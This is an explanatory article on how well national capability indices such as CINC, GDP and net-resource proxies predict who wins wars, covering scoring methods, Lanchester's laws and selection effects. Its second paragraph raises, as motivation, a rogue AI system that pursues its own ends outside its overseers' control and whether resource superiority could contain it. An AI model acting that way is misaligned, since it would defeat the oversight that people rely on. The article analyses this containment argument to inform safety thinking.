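# How well material capability indices predict who wins wars and rivalries

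## What the indices measure and how their predictions are scored

Material capability indices rank states by their population, factories, energy, soldiers and military spending. Political scientists began compiling them systematically in the 1960s to study why states go to war and which of them win. Anyone who compares the economies of two rivals is using a rough index of the same kind. People who make such comparisons usually expect the side with more resources to win. How confident should they be when one side has more of everything?

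People concerned with AI now ask how well material capability predicts who wins because of an argument about rogue AI systems, meaning systems that pursue their own ends outside the control of those responsible for them. The argument is that governments and companies acting lawfully should be able to contain a rogue system because they hold far more computing hardware and capital than it would. This assumes that the side with more resources will win, an expectation that wars between states have tested many times.

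No index measures power itself. The political scientist Robert Dahl defined power as A's ability to get B to do what B would otherwise not do. *The Balance of Power and War*, a chapter of an online textbook on conflict research, points out that measuring this would require knowing what B would have done without A's influence. Hans Morgenthau, a founder of the realist school in international relations, took a more practical approach and listed nine components of national power. Index builders mostly leave out national morale and the quality of diplomacy, which are harder to count than components such as population and industrial capacity. So when the higher-ranked side loses a war, the builders may have counted the wrong resources, or the outcome may have depended on something they never tried to count.

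### Gross resources: CINC and GDP

Conflict researchers most often use the Composite Index of National Capability, or CINC, which comes from the Correlates of War project, a long-running academic effort to collect data on wars. It has six components: how many people a state has, how many of them live in cities, how much iron and steel it makes, how much energy it uses, how many troops it keeps and how much it spends on its military. For each component the researcher adds up the figures of all states in a given year and divides one state's figure by that total, which gives the state's world share. CINC is the plain average of the six shares:

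CINC = (share of total population + share of urban population + share of iron and steel + share of energy + share of troops + share of military spending) ÷ 6

A state with 10% of the world's people, 12% of its city dwellers, 20% of its iron and steel, 15% of its energy consumption, 8% of its troops and 25% of its military spending has a CINC score of 0.15, the average of the six shares. To compare it with a rival, researchers compute the capability ratio, which is one side's score divided by the sum of both. Against a rival that scores 0.05, the state's ratio is 0.15 ÷ (0.15 + 0.05) = 0.75.

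That number means the stronger side holds three quarters of the pair's combined capabilities, as CINC measures them, not that it has a 75% chance of winning. Sides with that share might win more or less often than that, and the only way to find out is to check the record of wars.

The current release, Correlates of War's *National Material Capabilities (v7.0)*, covers the members of the state system from 1816 to 2022. The project warns that data quality varies greatly by state and year, and that quirks in each component make comparisons over time risky. A single error can change a state's score substantially. Version 3.0 listed Russia's troops in 2000 as 15,200 thousand instead of 1,004 thousand. Correcting that typo, in a data set with 72,000 entries, cut Russia's CINC score for the year from 0.11 to 0.05.

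The six-component index gives steel the same weight as military spending. *Assessing the Power of Nations* (Fisunoglu, Kang and colleagues, 2021) cites earlier work in which changing the weights made no meaningful difference and adding nuclear weapons as a seventh component changed the results only marginally. The *Relative National Power (POWER) Codebook* (Moyer, Markle and colleagues, 2024) nevertheless describes a Global Power Index whose weights change from one period to the next. Steel makes up a quarter of the score until 1944 and a fifth until 1959, then drops out, while nuclear weapons are included from 1945. Changing the weights seems closer to how most people think about power, since few would rank today's states by steel production, but it requires the index builder to make many more choices, and hindsight can influence each one.

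Fisunoglu and his co-authors criticize CINC itself more harshly. In their view, it grossly exaggerated Soviet strength before 1990 because Soviet leaders put so much of a weaker economy into the military. It also has China overtaking the United States in 1995, which they call simply incorrect. And because everything in CINC is a world share, scores move when states enter or leave the system. When new states join, world totals rise and the shares of all the old members fall, though nothing about those members has changed. Even the ratio between two old members' scores can shift. If the newcomers bring many people but little steel, the score of the more populous old member falls relative to that of the bigger steelmaker.

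Gross domestic product, the value of everything a country produces in a year, is the obvious alternative. In 1958, A. F. K. Organski proposed its close relative, gross national product, as an index of power. He reasoned that power comes from a population's ability to produce, and that governments can turn money into whatever they need, so an index need not count soldiers separately. GDP is also practical, because economic historians have estimated it as far back as two thousand years and anyone can update it. But economists can convert national figures either at market exchange rates or at purchasing power parity, which corrects for the fact that many things cost less in poorer countries. Fisunoglu and colleagues report that China passed the United States around 2015 at purchasing power parity but had not passed it at market rates. Which country ranks higher therefore depends on how the comparison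 values things like a Chinese soldier's wage.

### What is left after the bills

CINC and GDP both count gross resources, meaning everything a state produces or fields, without deducting what it spends to feed, police and defend itself. Michael Beckley, an American political scientist, argued in *The Power of Nations* (2018) that this is the wrong quantity, because a state can only use against a rival what remains after it has met its own costs. He deducts production, welfare and security costs. Production costs include the raw materials and other inputs used up in generating wealth and military forces, as well as damage such as pollution. Welfare costs are the expense of providing for the population, including food, health care and schooling. Security costs are the expense of policing the country and guarding it against its neighbours. All three are large in a populous country, which reduces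 what it can use abroad.

Nobody has accounts of such costs covering two centuries, so Beckley approximates net resources by multiplying GDP by GDP per head. GDP measures the size of the economy, and GDP per head roughly indicates how efficiently the country works and how much of its output its people do not immediately consume.

Multiplying GDP by GDP per head can reverse a ranking. Suppose state A has a GDP of $2 trillion and 1 billion people, and state B has a GDP of $1 trillion and 50 million people. A holds 67% of the pair's gross resources, measured by GDP. But GDP per head is $2,000 in A and $20,000 in B, so A scores 4 and B scores 20 (in units of a thousand trillion). A therefore holds only 17% of the pair's net resources.

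Despite its name, this formula subtracts nothing. Multiplying GDP by GDP per head is the same as squaring GDP and dividing by population, so a country that doubles its output with the same number of people quadruples its score. There is no particular reason why a state's true surplus should grow with the square of its output. Beckley offers the product as a proxy, and it has to be justified by how well it predicts, because it is not an amount of money that a treasury could spend.

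In 2020, Therese Anders, Christopher Fariss and Jonathan Markowitz introduced surplus domestic product, which is GDP minus the cost of keeping the whole population at bare subsistence, set at three dollars per person per day. They meant it to correct the way GDP overrates large, poor countries, where most output goes to subsistence. For state A, subsistence costs about $1.1 trillion a year and leaves roughly $0.9 trillion. For state B, it costs only about $55 billion and leaves about $0.95 trillion, so A's share of the two states' combined surplus is 49%.

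A is the clear favourite by GDP (67%) and about even with B by surplus domestic product (49%), while B is the overwhelming favourite by Beckley's proxy (17% for A). The two corrections differ in how they treat wealth above subsistence. Surplus domestic product subtracts three dollars a day per person, which removes more than half of A's output but less than 2% of the output of an economy that produces $60,000 a head. Between two rich countries, it therefore gives practically the same answer as GDP. Beckley's proxy still gives an advantage to the country with the higher output per head, however rich both are.

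This helps to explain why Fisunoglu and his co-authors, who compared a handful of large powers since 1980, found no evident difference between GDP and surplus domestic product, except that India, with its many poor, fared noticeably worse on the latter. They also object that both corrections assume poor societies cannot mobilise their people effectively, whereas North Vietnam did so very well despite being far poorer than South Vietnam. This objection should apply more strongly to Beckley's measure than to that of Anders and her colleagues, since his penalises poverty more heavily. Fisunoglu and his co-authors prefer to multiply GDP by a measure of political capacity, which combines life expectancy with how close a government comes to raising the most tax it feasibly could. That brings China near parity with the United States around 2019.

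### Counting weapons

The measures so far wholly or largely capture potential, meaning what a state could turn into fighting power if it chose to. *Material military power* (Souva 2023) instead counts the weapons states already have. Its index covers 1865 to 2019 and is based on major naval, air and land weapons, nuclear weapons and ballistic missiles. Souva created it because he thinks the usual measures have limited face validity: they tend to produce rankings that look wrong to people who know the subject.

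Souva's example is Beckley's proxy, which ranks Japan and Germany above Britain, France and Russia, even though only the last three have nuclear weapons. The formula produces this ranking because Japan and Germany have bigger economies than Britain and France at broadly similar incomes per head, and Russia is much poorer per head than the other four. Souva is surely right that the ranking is a poor guide to who would win a war that began tomorrow. It seems more reasonable as a guide to who could sustain a twenty-year arms race, because Japan and Germany could build a great many weapons if they decided to.

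Military spending is the component of CINC that comes closest to measuring arms, but a country's share of world spending can differ widely from its share of military equipment. The Modern War Institute, a research centre at the United States Military Academy at West Point, has published an account of a Military Equipment Index that counts each country's stocks of medium and heavy equipment. In 2015 Russia accounted for 4% of the world's military spending but 9.1% of its capabilities by this count, while Saudi Arabia accounted for over 5% of spending but around 1% of capabilities. Part of the gap must reflect equipment Russia inherited from the Soviet Union, and the count does not measure whether crews can use their equipment. But an index that rates Saudi forces above Russian ones because of their budget plainly omits part of military strength.

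Much of the argument about indices concerns whether their rankings are plausible. Souva thinks a sensible ranking should not put Japan above Russia, and Fisunoglu and his co-authors reject CINC partly because few people would agree that China dominated world politics after 1995. These complaints are reasonable, but they judge an index by whether it matches what experts already believe. If experts overrate nuclear weapons or underrate poor countries, an index that matches their beliefs will contain the same error. Souva also finds that his measure predicts war outcomes better than the alternatives. This is stronger evidence, but it requires some agreement on what counts as predicting well.

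### How to score a prediction

Gleditsch (2022) argues in *One without the Other?* that policy advice always contains claims about the future, so we should hold it to the standards of prediction. Someone who advises outbuilding a rival, for example, is predicting that the bigger builder will come out ahead.

The simplest score is the success rate, the percentage of decided conflicts won by the side that an index ranks higher. It means little without a baseline. A coin toss would be right 50% of the time, so an index with a 55% success rate is only slightly better than chance. Simple rules, such as betting on whichever side started the war, are often harder to beat than a coin toss. Suppose that this rule picks the winner in 60 of 100 wars and an index does so in 65. The index is fifteen points better than a coin toss but only five points better than the rule, which doesn't require compiling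 steel and energy statistics.

Wars are also scarce, which makes success rates imprecise. With 100 wars, an observed success rate of 65% is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 56% to 74%. Comparing two indices is harder still. The textbook chapter notes that the usual measures of power all correlate strongly, so any two of them will favour the same side in most wars, and only the wars where they disagree can show which one predicts better. If they disagree on 15 wars in 100, and one index gets 11 of these right and the other 4, their success rates differ by seven points. But if the two were equally good, a split at least that uneven would still occur about one time in eight. Beckley reports higher success rates for net resources than for gross ones, and any such comparison depends on the pairs of states, like A and B above, that the two methods rank differently.

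A success rate also ignores how sure the forecaster was. Probability scores take that into account. The most common is the Brier score: take the probability that the forecaster gave to an outcome, subtract 1 if the outcome happened or 0 if it did not, and square the result. Lower is better. Imagine ten wars of which the stronger side wins seven. One forecaster gives the stronger side a 70% chance every time, and another gives it 95%. Both name the same favourites, so both have a success rate of 70%. Here is how they score on average, next to someone who always answers 50%:

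| Probability given to the stronger side | Penalty when it wins | Penalty when it loses | Average over the ten wars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 95% | 0.0025 | 0.9025 | 0.27 |

The logarithmic score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened, so lower scores are better. It penalizes confident errors heavily. A forecaster who gives 99% to the wrong outcome scores 4.6, while one who gives each side 50% scores 0.7 every time. This score is the most relevant to how confident a forecaster should be, because someone who treats a rule as nearly certain can score worse than a coin toss even if the rule is right more often than not.

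To use such a score on CINC, a researcher first has to convert capability ratios into probabilities, and usually does so by fitting a curve to past wars. Here a familiar trap opens. With enough adjustable terms, a formula can match any set of past cases, including the accidents in them that will never recur. How well it matches the cases used to build it is its in-sample fit. An out-of-sample test asks it to predict cases that played no part in building it. One can set aside a tenth of the wars, build the formula on the rest, predict the missing tenth, and repeat until every war has had its turn. Or one can build it on wars up to some date and predict the later ones, which is closer to what a government has to do. The more freedom a method has, the more it needs this treatment, and Carroll and Kenkel (2019), in *Prediction, Proxies, and Power*, who used machine learning to build a score for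 militarized disputes out of CINC's own data, gave their method a lot of freedom. (A militarized dispute is a confrontation in which states threaten, display or use force, whether or not it becomes a war.)

Even a bare rule such as "the side with the higher GDP wins", which has no terms to adjust, is not entirely safe from overfitting. Whoever proposes an index already knows how the famous wars ended, and may have discarded other formulas that got them wrong.

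A strong statistical relationship does not guarantee useful predictions. *The Balance of Power and War* examines who starts conflicts, not who wins them, using pairs of states from 1816 to 2014. It finds that a state with a higher CINC score relative to another's was more likely to start a confrontation. If power had no effect, the odds of finding so strong a link by chance would be far below one in a billion. But moving from the weakest to the strongest position changed the predicted probability of a confrontation by a negligible amount. The paper then counts each pair once instead of twice and tests only whether a confrontation broke out, whoever began it. With this small change in how the same data were arranged, a bigger imbalance of power went with less conflict, which seems to support the opposite theory. The two findings may both be true, since the stronger state in a pair could start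 more of the fights even though lopsided pairs fight less.

A success rate counts only decided conflicts, so it leaves out draws and can make an index look more accurate than it is. If the stronger side wins 60 of 100 wars, loses 20 and draws 20, its success rate is 75%, though it won only 60% of its wars. For a great power, a draw may amount to a defeat. The researcher also has to decide what counts as a draw. The Korean War ended in 1953 close to where it began, and it can be scored as a stalemate or as a successful defence of the South, depending on whose aims are used as the measure.

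Coalition wars are even harder to score. Germany overran most of Belgium in 1914, but Belgium finished the First World War among the victors. A researcher who breaks the war into pairs of states will record that Belgium beat Germany and count this as a failure of every index. The war also yields dozens of such pairs, which are not independent tests. Treating each coalition as a single side avoids these problems but requires deciding when to count each member. The United States, for example, joined in April 1917. Including American resources from the start gives the Allies an advantage they lacked for most of the war, while excluding them ignores much of what the Allies had at the end.

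Net resources are also harder to calculate for coalitions. A coalition's CINC score is the sum of its members' scores, but Beckley's proxy gives different results depending on whether the states are scored separately or together. If states A and B from the earlier example become allies, adding their separate scores of 4 and 20 gives 24. Applying the formula to the coalition as a whole, with $3 trillion of output and 1.05 billion people, gives about 8.6. The second method implies that B becomes much weaker by gaining an ally with twice its economic output.

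## Why more resources should bring victory, in theory

Suppose an index builder has settled all these questions and knows that one side has nine times the resources of the other. To get from there to a chance of winning, economists use a contest success function, a formula that takes what each side puts into a contest and returns each side's probability of winning it. The commonest version comes from Gordon Tullock, an economist who used it to study lobbying:

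p = r^m ÷ (r^m + 1)

Here p is the stronger side's chance of winning, r is the ratio of its resources to its opponent's, and m is a number that fixes how decisive resources are. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, calls m the "mass effect parameter" and treats battles, lawsuits, strikes and election campaigns as contests of the same general kind. The stronger side's chance of winning depends on m at least as much as on r:

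| | r = 1.5 | r = 3 | r = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| m = 0.5 | 55% | 63% | 75% |
| m = 1 | 60% | 75% | 90% |
| m = 2 | 69% | 90% | 98.8% |

A side with nine times its rival's resources loses one contest in four if m is 0.5, and about one in 82 if m is 2. To have a 90% chance of winning, a state needs 81 times its rival's resources if m is 0.5, and three times as much if m is 2. A capability ratio of 0.75 means that one side has three times the other's resources (r = 3), and it equals that side's probability of winning only if m is 1.

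No index contains m, so researchers have to estimate it from past fights. In *Three Essays on Conflict and Cooperation*, Hwang (2009) used the number of men on each side to estimate an m of 0.70 for 315 battles in seventeenth-century Europe. For 188 engagements of the Second World War, he estimated 3.42. At r = 3, the larger side has a 68% chance of winning under the first estimate and a 98% chance under the second.

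Part of the gap between 0.70 and 3.42 is probably due to a difference in measurement, so it does not by itself show that mass became far more decisive as weapons improved. The Second World War data give ratios of combat power rather than headcounts. Trevor Dupuy, a retired American colonel, calculated these ratios by adjusting numbers for weapons, terrain and other circumstances. The better a measure captures the factors that decide a fight, the more reliably the side it favours wins, and the higher the fitted m. By the same reasoning, m should be lower for an index as crude as CINC than for true fighting strength.

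Both estimates are also for individual battles. A war may contain many battles, and small advantages add up. If a side had a 60% chance of winning each battle and the battles were independent, it would win a best-of-eleven series about 75% of the time. Real battles are seldom independent, since the loser of the first may have no army left for the second, but the stronger side should still win a long war more reliably than a single battle.

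A more basic problem is that r is the ratio of the resources each side commits, whereas indices measure the resources each side has. If a state has nine times its opponent's resources but spends only a ninth of them on a war, and the opponent spends everything, then r = 1 and the chances are even whatever the value of m.

Hirshleifer proposed an alternative in which the odds depend on the difference between the two sides' commitments, not their ratio: p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−kd)), where d is that difference and k takes the place of m. With k at 0.04, 20 units against 10 give the larger side a 60% chance of winning, and 200 against 100 give it 98%. Tullock's formula gives the larger side the same chance in both contests, because the ratio is 2 to 1 each time. Hirshleifer thought the ratio form suited close to ideal conditions, with an undifferentiated battlefield, full information and weapons that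 stay equally effective. He thought the difference form suited wars with sanctuaries, poor information and tired victors, in which a side that commits nothing may still keep something. If he is right, a capability ratio leaves out relevant information, because it doesn't record the absolute size of the gap.

The ratio form was slightly more accurate than the difference form on Hwang's seventeenth-century battles, correctly predicting the winner in 67.6% of them compared with 65.4%. Both figures are in-sample and come from formulas that also accounted for which army was fighting and in which war.

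### Lanchester's laws

A contest success function links resources to victory by assumption. In 1914 the British engineer Frederick Lanchester tried to derive such a link from the way soldiers kill each other.

Imagine that every soldier can see and shoot at every enemy, and that fire shifts at once from the fallen to those still standing. Army X, with x soldiers, then loses men at a rate that depends only on how many enemies are shooting, and the same holds for army Y:

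dx/dt = −by and dy/dt = −ax

where a is the rate at which one soldier of X disables enemies and b is the rate for one soldier of Y. Dividing one equation by the other and integrating shows that ax² − by² stays constant for the whole battle. The side with the larger product of quality and squared numbers therefore still has soldiers when the other has none. This is the square law, and under it an army that faces three times its number needs soldiers nine times as effective to hold even. Numbers count twice because each extra soldier adds to his own side's fire and also gives the enemy one more target to deal with.

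Now imagine that soldiers fire into an area without seeing whom they hit, like gunners who shell a wood. Hits then depend on how many are shooting and also on how thickly the targets stand, so both army sizes enter each equation:

dx/dt = −bxy and dy/dt = −axy

Here ax − by stays constant, so threefold quality is enough to offset threefold numbers. This is the linear law. It also describes a series of single combats in a narrow pass, where the larger army's extra men have to wait their turn. If 3,000 soldiers fight 1,000 of equal quality to the finish, the larger army loses about 170 men under the square law and 1,000 under the linear law.

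Lanchester used his square law to illustrate the value of concentration. Under the law, an army of 1,800 that meets 3,000 equally effective soldiers all at once is wiped out. If the 3,000 arrive in three successive groups of 1,000, the 1,800 destroy every group and have about 490 men left. The index score is the same in both cases. So even under the theory most favourable to numbers, the result depends on how commanders deploy their troops.

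Hirshleifer points out that Lanchester's laws, taken literally, make victory certain for whichever side is larger after adjustment for quality, which amounts to Tullock's formula with an infinite m. Hwang considers this literal reading misleading. He treats the equations as an approximation to a random process that works well for large armies and uneven matches but poorly for small armies or close matches.

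Most tests of the laws have not supported them. *Lanchester's Square Law in Theory and Practice* (Johnson 1990) reports that attempts to verify the square law have had mixed results and failed in most cases. The best-known success, which Hwang mentions, is the battle of Iwo Jima in 1945. That battle fits the assumptions unusually well because the Japanese garrison was cut off on a small island and fought almost to the last man.

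Lanchester's laws have fitted larger campaigns less well. *Attrition Models of the Ardennes Campaign* (1998) covers the whole German offensive in Belgium and Luxembourg in the winter of 1944–45, including air sorties, and finds that neither the square law nor the linear law fits. Lucas and Turkes (2004), in *Fitting Lanchester Equations to the Battles of Kursk and Ardennes*, used daily figures from that campaign and from the 1943 tank battle at Kursk. With the right coefficients for each, the square law, the linear law and a third, logarithmic version all fitted about equally badly.

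Some results fall outside the range that Lanchester's laws predict. The Dupuy Institute (2018), a research organisation that compiles data on historical battles, describes a regression by an analyst named Willard that related the two sides' casualties to their initial numbers. Its exponent should lie between 0 and 1 if real battles follow a mix of the two laws, but Willard's estimates ran from −0.27 to −0.87. A negative exponent means that the more a side outnumbered its enemy, the worse its losses were relative to the enemy's. Larger armies may have done more of the attacking, often against prepared positions, which Lanchester's equations leave out.

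The Dupuy Institute's *Lanchester equations have been weighed* (2016) reports nine consecutive tests that failed to establish the square law and could not really establish the linear one. The institute was not involved in eight of the tests, but all used data it had developed, so any flaw in those data could have affected every test. In a separate analysis of 628 cases, the institute found that the relation between force ratios and casualty ratios was much the same in 1600–1900 as in 1904–1991. Lanchester had argued that modern firearms created the conditions for the square law, so he would have expected this relation to change.

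These tests concern casualties rather than who won, and they do not show that numbers are unimportant. But they remove the reason for squaring an advantage, so one cannot cite Lanchester to claim that only a ninefold superiority in skill could offset a threefold advantage in resources. Lucas and Turkes also found that no law with fixed killing rates fits well, which suggests that soldiers' effectiveness against the enemy changes during a battle. One possible explanation, based on Stephen Biddle's theory of force employment, is doctrine and tactics.

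Lanchester's equations also leave out reinforcements, which is where national resources should matter most. In *Modelling War*, Bellany (1999) adapts the equations to whole wars by borrowing from ecology the idea of carrying capacity, here the largest force that each side's economy and population can maintain. A state can lose its first army and still win if it can raise another. This seems a better theoretical argument for indices than either of Lanchester's laws, but it applies only if the war lasts long enough for the second army to arrive.

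### Distance and the willingness to suffer

An army that fights far from home uses part of its strength to get there and stay supplied. The economist Kenneth Boulding called the rate at which a state's usable power falls with distance the loss-of-strength gradient. Suppose a state with a strength of 100 loses 15% of its remaining strength with every 1,000 kilometres, and attacks a state with a strength of 40 that is 5,000 kilometres away. About 44 of the 100 units arrive. The strength ratio falls from 2.5 to 1.1 and, with m at 2, the stronger state's chance of winning drops from 86% to 55%.

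CINC and GDP don't account for where a war happens. *Power, Parity, and Place* (2025), an article in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, argues that researchers misjudge relative power when they ignore how it declines with distance. Researchers still disagree about whether evenly matched or lopsided pairs of states get into more disputes. The error is unlikely to be random, because large and powerful countries have both better means and stronger incentives to enter conflicts, according to *Gravitating toward War* (Hegre 2008), and they are the ones that can fight on other continents. An index that ignores distance will therefore tend to overrate the stronger side in the wars that only a strong state could have started. Correcting for this requires an estimate of how quickly power declines with distance, which must differ between a land army in 1850 and a carrier fleet today.

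Distance reduces the force a state can bring to bear, and resolve determines how long the state will keep fighting. *War power and the willingness to suffer* (Rosen, 1972) argues that a weaker side can make up for its lack of strength by accepting more pain. In a simple version of this idea, each side inflicts harm in proportion to its strength, and the war ends when one side has suffered as much as it will bear. If the strong side inflicts 9 units of harm a month and the weak side inflicts 1, the weak side needs nine times the tolerance to break even. If the weak side will bear 180 units and the strong side only 10, the strong side gives up after 10 months, while the weak side could last 20.

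Strength and tolerance are not entirely separate, because using strength can also hurt the side that uses it. *The Power to Hurt* (2003) gives an example from Vietnam. Bombing irrigation works might have hurt Hanoi badly, but the Johnson administration forbade it for fear of bringing China into the war. Any index would count the American bombers, even though some ways of using them were too dangerous.

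How much a side wants to win also affects how much it commits. Hirshleifer gives an example of a contest of the difference type between two players whose efforts are equally effective. One values the prize at 400 and the other at 100. With k at 0.04, the first commits about 66 units of effort, the second's best reply is to commit nothing, and the first has a 93% chance of winning. The example doesn't specify which player is richer, so the one that stays out could be a great power and the likely winner a much smaller state.

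Nobody can reliably measure resolve before a war. If analysts infer it from the result, they can explain every upset by saying that the winner cared more, but they can't use that explanation to predict who will win. Those who emphasise material strength can fairly ask for an indicator of resolve that was available before the war began. Theories of asymmetric war propose several, such as whether a side is fighting for its survival. A rich state may also be less willing to bear losses, but it can often reduce them by buying armour, field hospitals and long-range weapons.

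### Which wars get fought

Everything so far is about what would happen if two sides fought. But states have some choice about whether to fight, so the wars on record are not a random sample of possible wars. Political scientists call the resulting distortion a selection effect.

Current theory treats war as a failure of bargaining, as the University of California's Institute on Global Conflict and Cooperation (IGCC, 2025) explains. Fighting is so destructive that there is usually some settlement both sides would prefer, and the puzzle is why they fail to reach it. Hwang summarises the influential answer that the political scientist James Fearon gave in 1995. Leaders know things about their own strength and determination that their opponents do not, and they have reason to bluff. They may also be unable to commit to keeping a bargain.

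If states bargain, the balance of strength alone does not determine whether they fight. In the one-period version of the model in *A Theory of Power Wars* (Herrera, Morelli and Nunnari, 2020), a state attacks only if its share of military power exceeds its share of the peacetime benefits by more than the cost of war. A state with 90% of the power and 60% of the benefits will attack whenever war costs less than 30% of what is at stake, but a state with 90% of both has nothing to gain. Kim and Morrow argue that when everyone can foresee a state's rise, the declining side makes concessions along the way, so the grievances that might cause a major war do not build up. Peace terms therefore already reflect the strength that everyone can see, and wars should tend to break out over strength that is hidden.

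For example, suppose there are 100 disputes, each over something worth 100 units. According to an index, one side in each dispute has three times the resources of the other, which at m = 1 means a 75% chance of winning. The weaker side currently holds 25 of the 100 units, in line with its strength, and each side would lose 10 units by going to war, whether or not it won. The index is right on average, but the weaker side's true chance of winning varies between disputes because of terrain, tactics, morale and other factors the index omits.

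| Disputes | Weaker side's true chance of winning | Value of war to the weaker side | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 25% | 25 − 10 = 15 | Keeps its 25 units in peace |
| 20 | 45% | 45 − 10 = 35 | Fights |
| 20 | 5% | 5 − 10 = −5 | Concedes |

In the 60 ordinary disputes, the weaker side would rather keep its 25 units than fight for an expected 15. In 20 others, it has a hidden advantage, and war is worth 35 to it. The stronger side could prevent those wars by offering 35 units, but it cannot tell which opponents have the advantage, because all of them would claim it if that got them a better offer. If it offers 35 to all 80, it keeps 65 units in each dispute, or 5,200 in total. If it offers only 25, it keeps 75 units in each of the 60 peaceful disputes and can expect 55 − 10 = 45 from each of the 20 wars, or 5,400 in total. The lower offer leaves it with more, so it accepts the wars.

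In the last 20 disputes, both sides know that the weaker one is nearly helpless. War is worth 95 − 10 = 85 to the stronger side, more than the 75 units it already has, so its threat to attack is credible and the weaker side gives up its share without a fight.

Suppose that in each of 100 disputes one side has three times the other's resources, and that the stronger side would win 75 if all of them led to war. Only 20 do, because the weaker side fights only when it has some advantage the index does not measure. The stronger side can expect to win 11 of those 20 wars, or 55%, which understates the effect of resources by twenty percentage points. A researcher who studied only the wars would wrongly conclude that a threefold advantage in resources barely improves a side's chance of winning.

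The count of wars also omits the 20 disputes that the stronger side won without fighting because the other side gave in. Across the wars and these disputes together, the stronger side prevailed in 31 of 40 cases, or 78%. This total still leaves out the 60 quiet disputes, in which the stronger side kept three quarters of what was at stake and nobody recorded an event.

This is a good argument for trusting resources more than the success rate suggests, but it depends on the weaker side being able to judge its position and avoid hopeless fights. If the 20 nearly helpless states had refused to concede, out of pride or bad information, the stronger side would have won 19 of those wars too. Its record would then be 30 wins in 40, the 75% that the index implied. A strong state that secretly knows of an opponent's weakness can instead raise the stronger side's success rate by attacking only where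 it expects to win easily.

Lindley and Schildkraut found that the states that started wars won more than 70% of them before 1900 but only about a third since 1945. They conclude that miscalculation has become much more common. Some of the states that started wars and lost may still have reasoned correctly, like the weaker states in the example, which are right to fight with a 45% chance of winning. But a success rate of one third makes it hard to believe that modern governments choose their wars as carefully as the selection argument assumes.

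A list of wars cannot show how large the distortion is, because it omits the disputes that were settled without war. A defender of indices can therefore blame selection for any upset, much as others can credit resolve. But the argument does make one prediction that can be tested on wars alone. The side with more resources should win a larger share of the wars in which the attacker wants all of the other state's territory and offers no terms than of wars in general. A state attacked this way has to fight or disappear, whether or not it has hidden advantages, so these wars should be largely free of selection by the weaker side.

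## How often the richer or larger side has won wars between states

The side with more resources has won between 56% and 78% of wars that produced a winner. The figure depends on which resources researchers count, and at least as much on which wars they leave out.

### Wars with one state on each side

The highest figure comes from *The Power of Nations* (2018), Beckley's article in the journal *International Security*. It covers 54 wars between 1816 and 2010 that had a single state on each side.

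| Measure | Success rate | Wars won by the higher-ranked side | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP | 68% | about 37 of 54 | 55–79% |
| CINC | 70% | about 38 of 54 | 57–81% |
| Net resources (GDP × GDP per head) | 78% | about 42 of 54 | 65–87% |

All three measures did better than chance. Guessing by coin flip would get 38 or more of 54 wars right only about one time in 500, so material strength, or something correlated with it, clearly affected who won.

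It is much harder to say which measure is best. Net resources correctly predicted the winner in four more wars than CINC did. The evidence would be strongest if the two measures disagreed on exactly four wars and net resources were correct in all of them, but two equally good measures would still produce a split that lopsided one time in eight. If they disagreed on ten wars and net resources were correct in seven, the chance of a split at least that lopsided would be about one in three. Net resources lead GDP by five wars, and the chance in the most favourable case is one in sixteen. Researchers usually want a chance of one in twenty or less before they call a difference real, so neither lead meets that standard.

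The measures disagree mostly on wars involving Russia, China or Israel. Russia and China have long been large but poor per head, so gross measures rank them higher than net resources do. Net resources rank Israel higher than gross measures do, because it has been smaller but richer per head than its enemies. A country with a tenth of its enemy's population and five times its income per head has half the enemy's GDP but two and a half times its net resources. Israel was in roughly this position against Egypt around 1970.

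That pattern supports Beckley's theory, which predicts it. But several wars by one state are not independent tests. Israel fought the same neighbours repeatedly with much the same army, and if that army was good for reasons unrelated to income, its quality could explain much of a four-war lead.

Leaving out coalition wars avoids the problem of how to count allies, which is especially difficult for net resources, but it also excludes both world wars, the Korean War and the Gulf War of 1991. A government deciding whether to start a war can't be sure that it will stay bilateral, as the wars in this sample did. The 70% success rate in these wars therefore slightly overstates CINC's value as a guide to that decision.

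thirdwave's *The Power of Nations Code* (2021), a personal blog post, reruns part of the analysis on the data Beckley made public. It excludes draws and states that joined a war late, leaving 141 attacker-target pairs. The side with more net resources won in 107 of them, or 76%. Many of the pairs presumably come from wars with several participants, since 141 is far more than 54.

The post also compares the measures by R², the share of the variation in outcomes that a line fitted to each measure accounts for. CINC accounts for 7%, GDP for 12% and net resources for 26%. The measures differ more in R² than in success rates, partly because R² also uses the size of each side's advantage. This is a blogger's calculation, and pairs from the same war tend to share an outcome, so the 141 pairs are weaker evidence than 141 independent cases would be. The results still point in the same direction as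 the published figures.

Beckley also reran 24 published studies that had used GDP or CINC to measure power, substituting his own proxy. In most cases the models then fitted their data better. The strength of this evidence depends on how many studies improved. A proxy no better than the measure it replaced would still improve the fit in about half of them, and it would take 18 out of 24 to reach statistical significance at the 5 percent level. The studies are also not independent, since much of the field uses the same Correlates of War data, and the fit was not tested on new data. Scholars use measures of power to explain many things besides victory, such as who allies with whom, so a better fit suggests that the proxy captures something about power in general. It is weaker evidence that the proxy can predict who wins wars.

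### Biddle's coin flips

Stephen Biddle is far more critical of the same indices. In *Military Power* (2006, first published in 2004), he called the standard measures "no better than coin flips at predicting real military outcomes". He explains this by force employment, or how armies use their troops and weapons in battle. He argues that since about 1900, firepower has been so lethal that troops who move in the open die before their numbers can matter. Armies survive by using cover, dispersing, suppressing enemy fire and coordinating different weapons, which many states cannot manage. In his view, a large economy helps a state only if its army has these skills.

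Beckley finds 70% and Biddle a coin flip partly because they mean different things by an outcome. Beckley counts who won the war. Biddle defines military capability by casualties, the ground an army takes or holds, and the time this requires, and he grants that a militarily weak but determined state can win a war against a stronger one that cares less. The Wilson Quarterly (2010), summarising this line of research for general readers, presents the coin-flip result as a finding about victory in battle. An index might predict wars better than battles, since a rich state can replace a lost army.

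Biddle and Beckley also look at different periods. Biddle's theory concerns warfare since 1900, and he draws on the 46 twentieth-century interstate wars in the Correlates of War data, 40 of which he classes as mainly conventional land wars. Beckley's sample starts in 1816. Small samples also make the results uncertain. Suppose an index predicted the winner in 25 of 46 wars, or 54%, which is close to chance. Its true rate could be anywhere from about 40% to 68%, and an index that was right 68% of the time would be quite useful.

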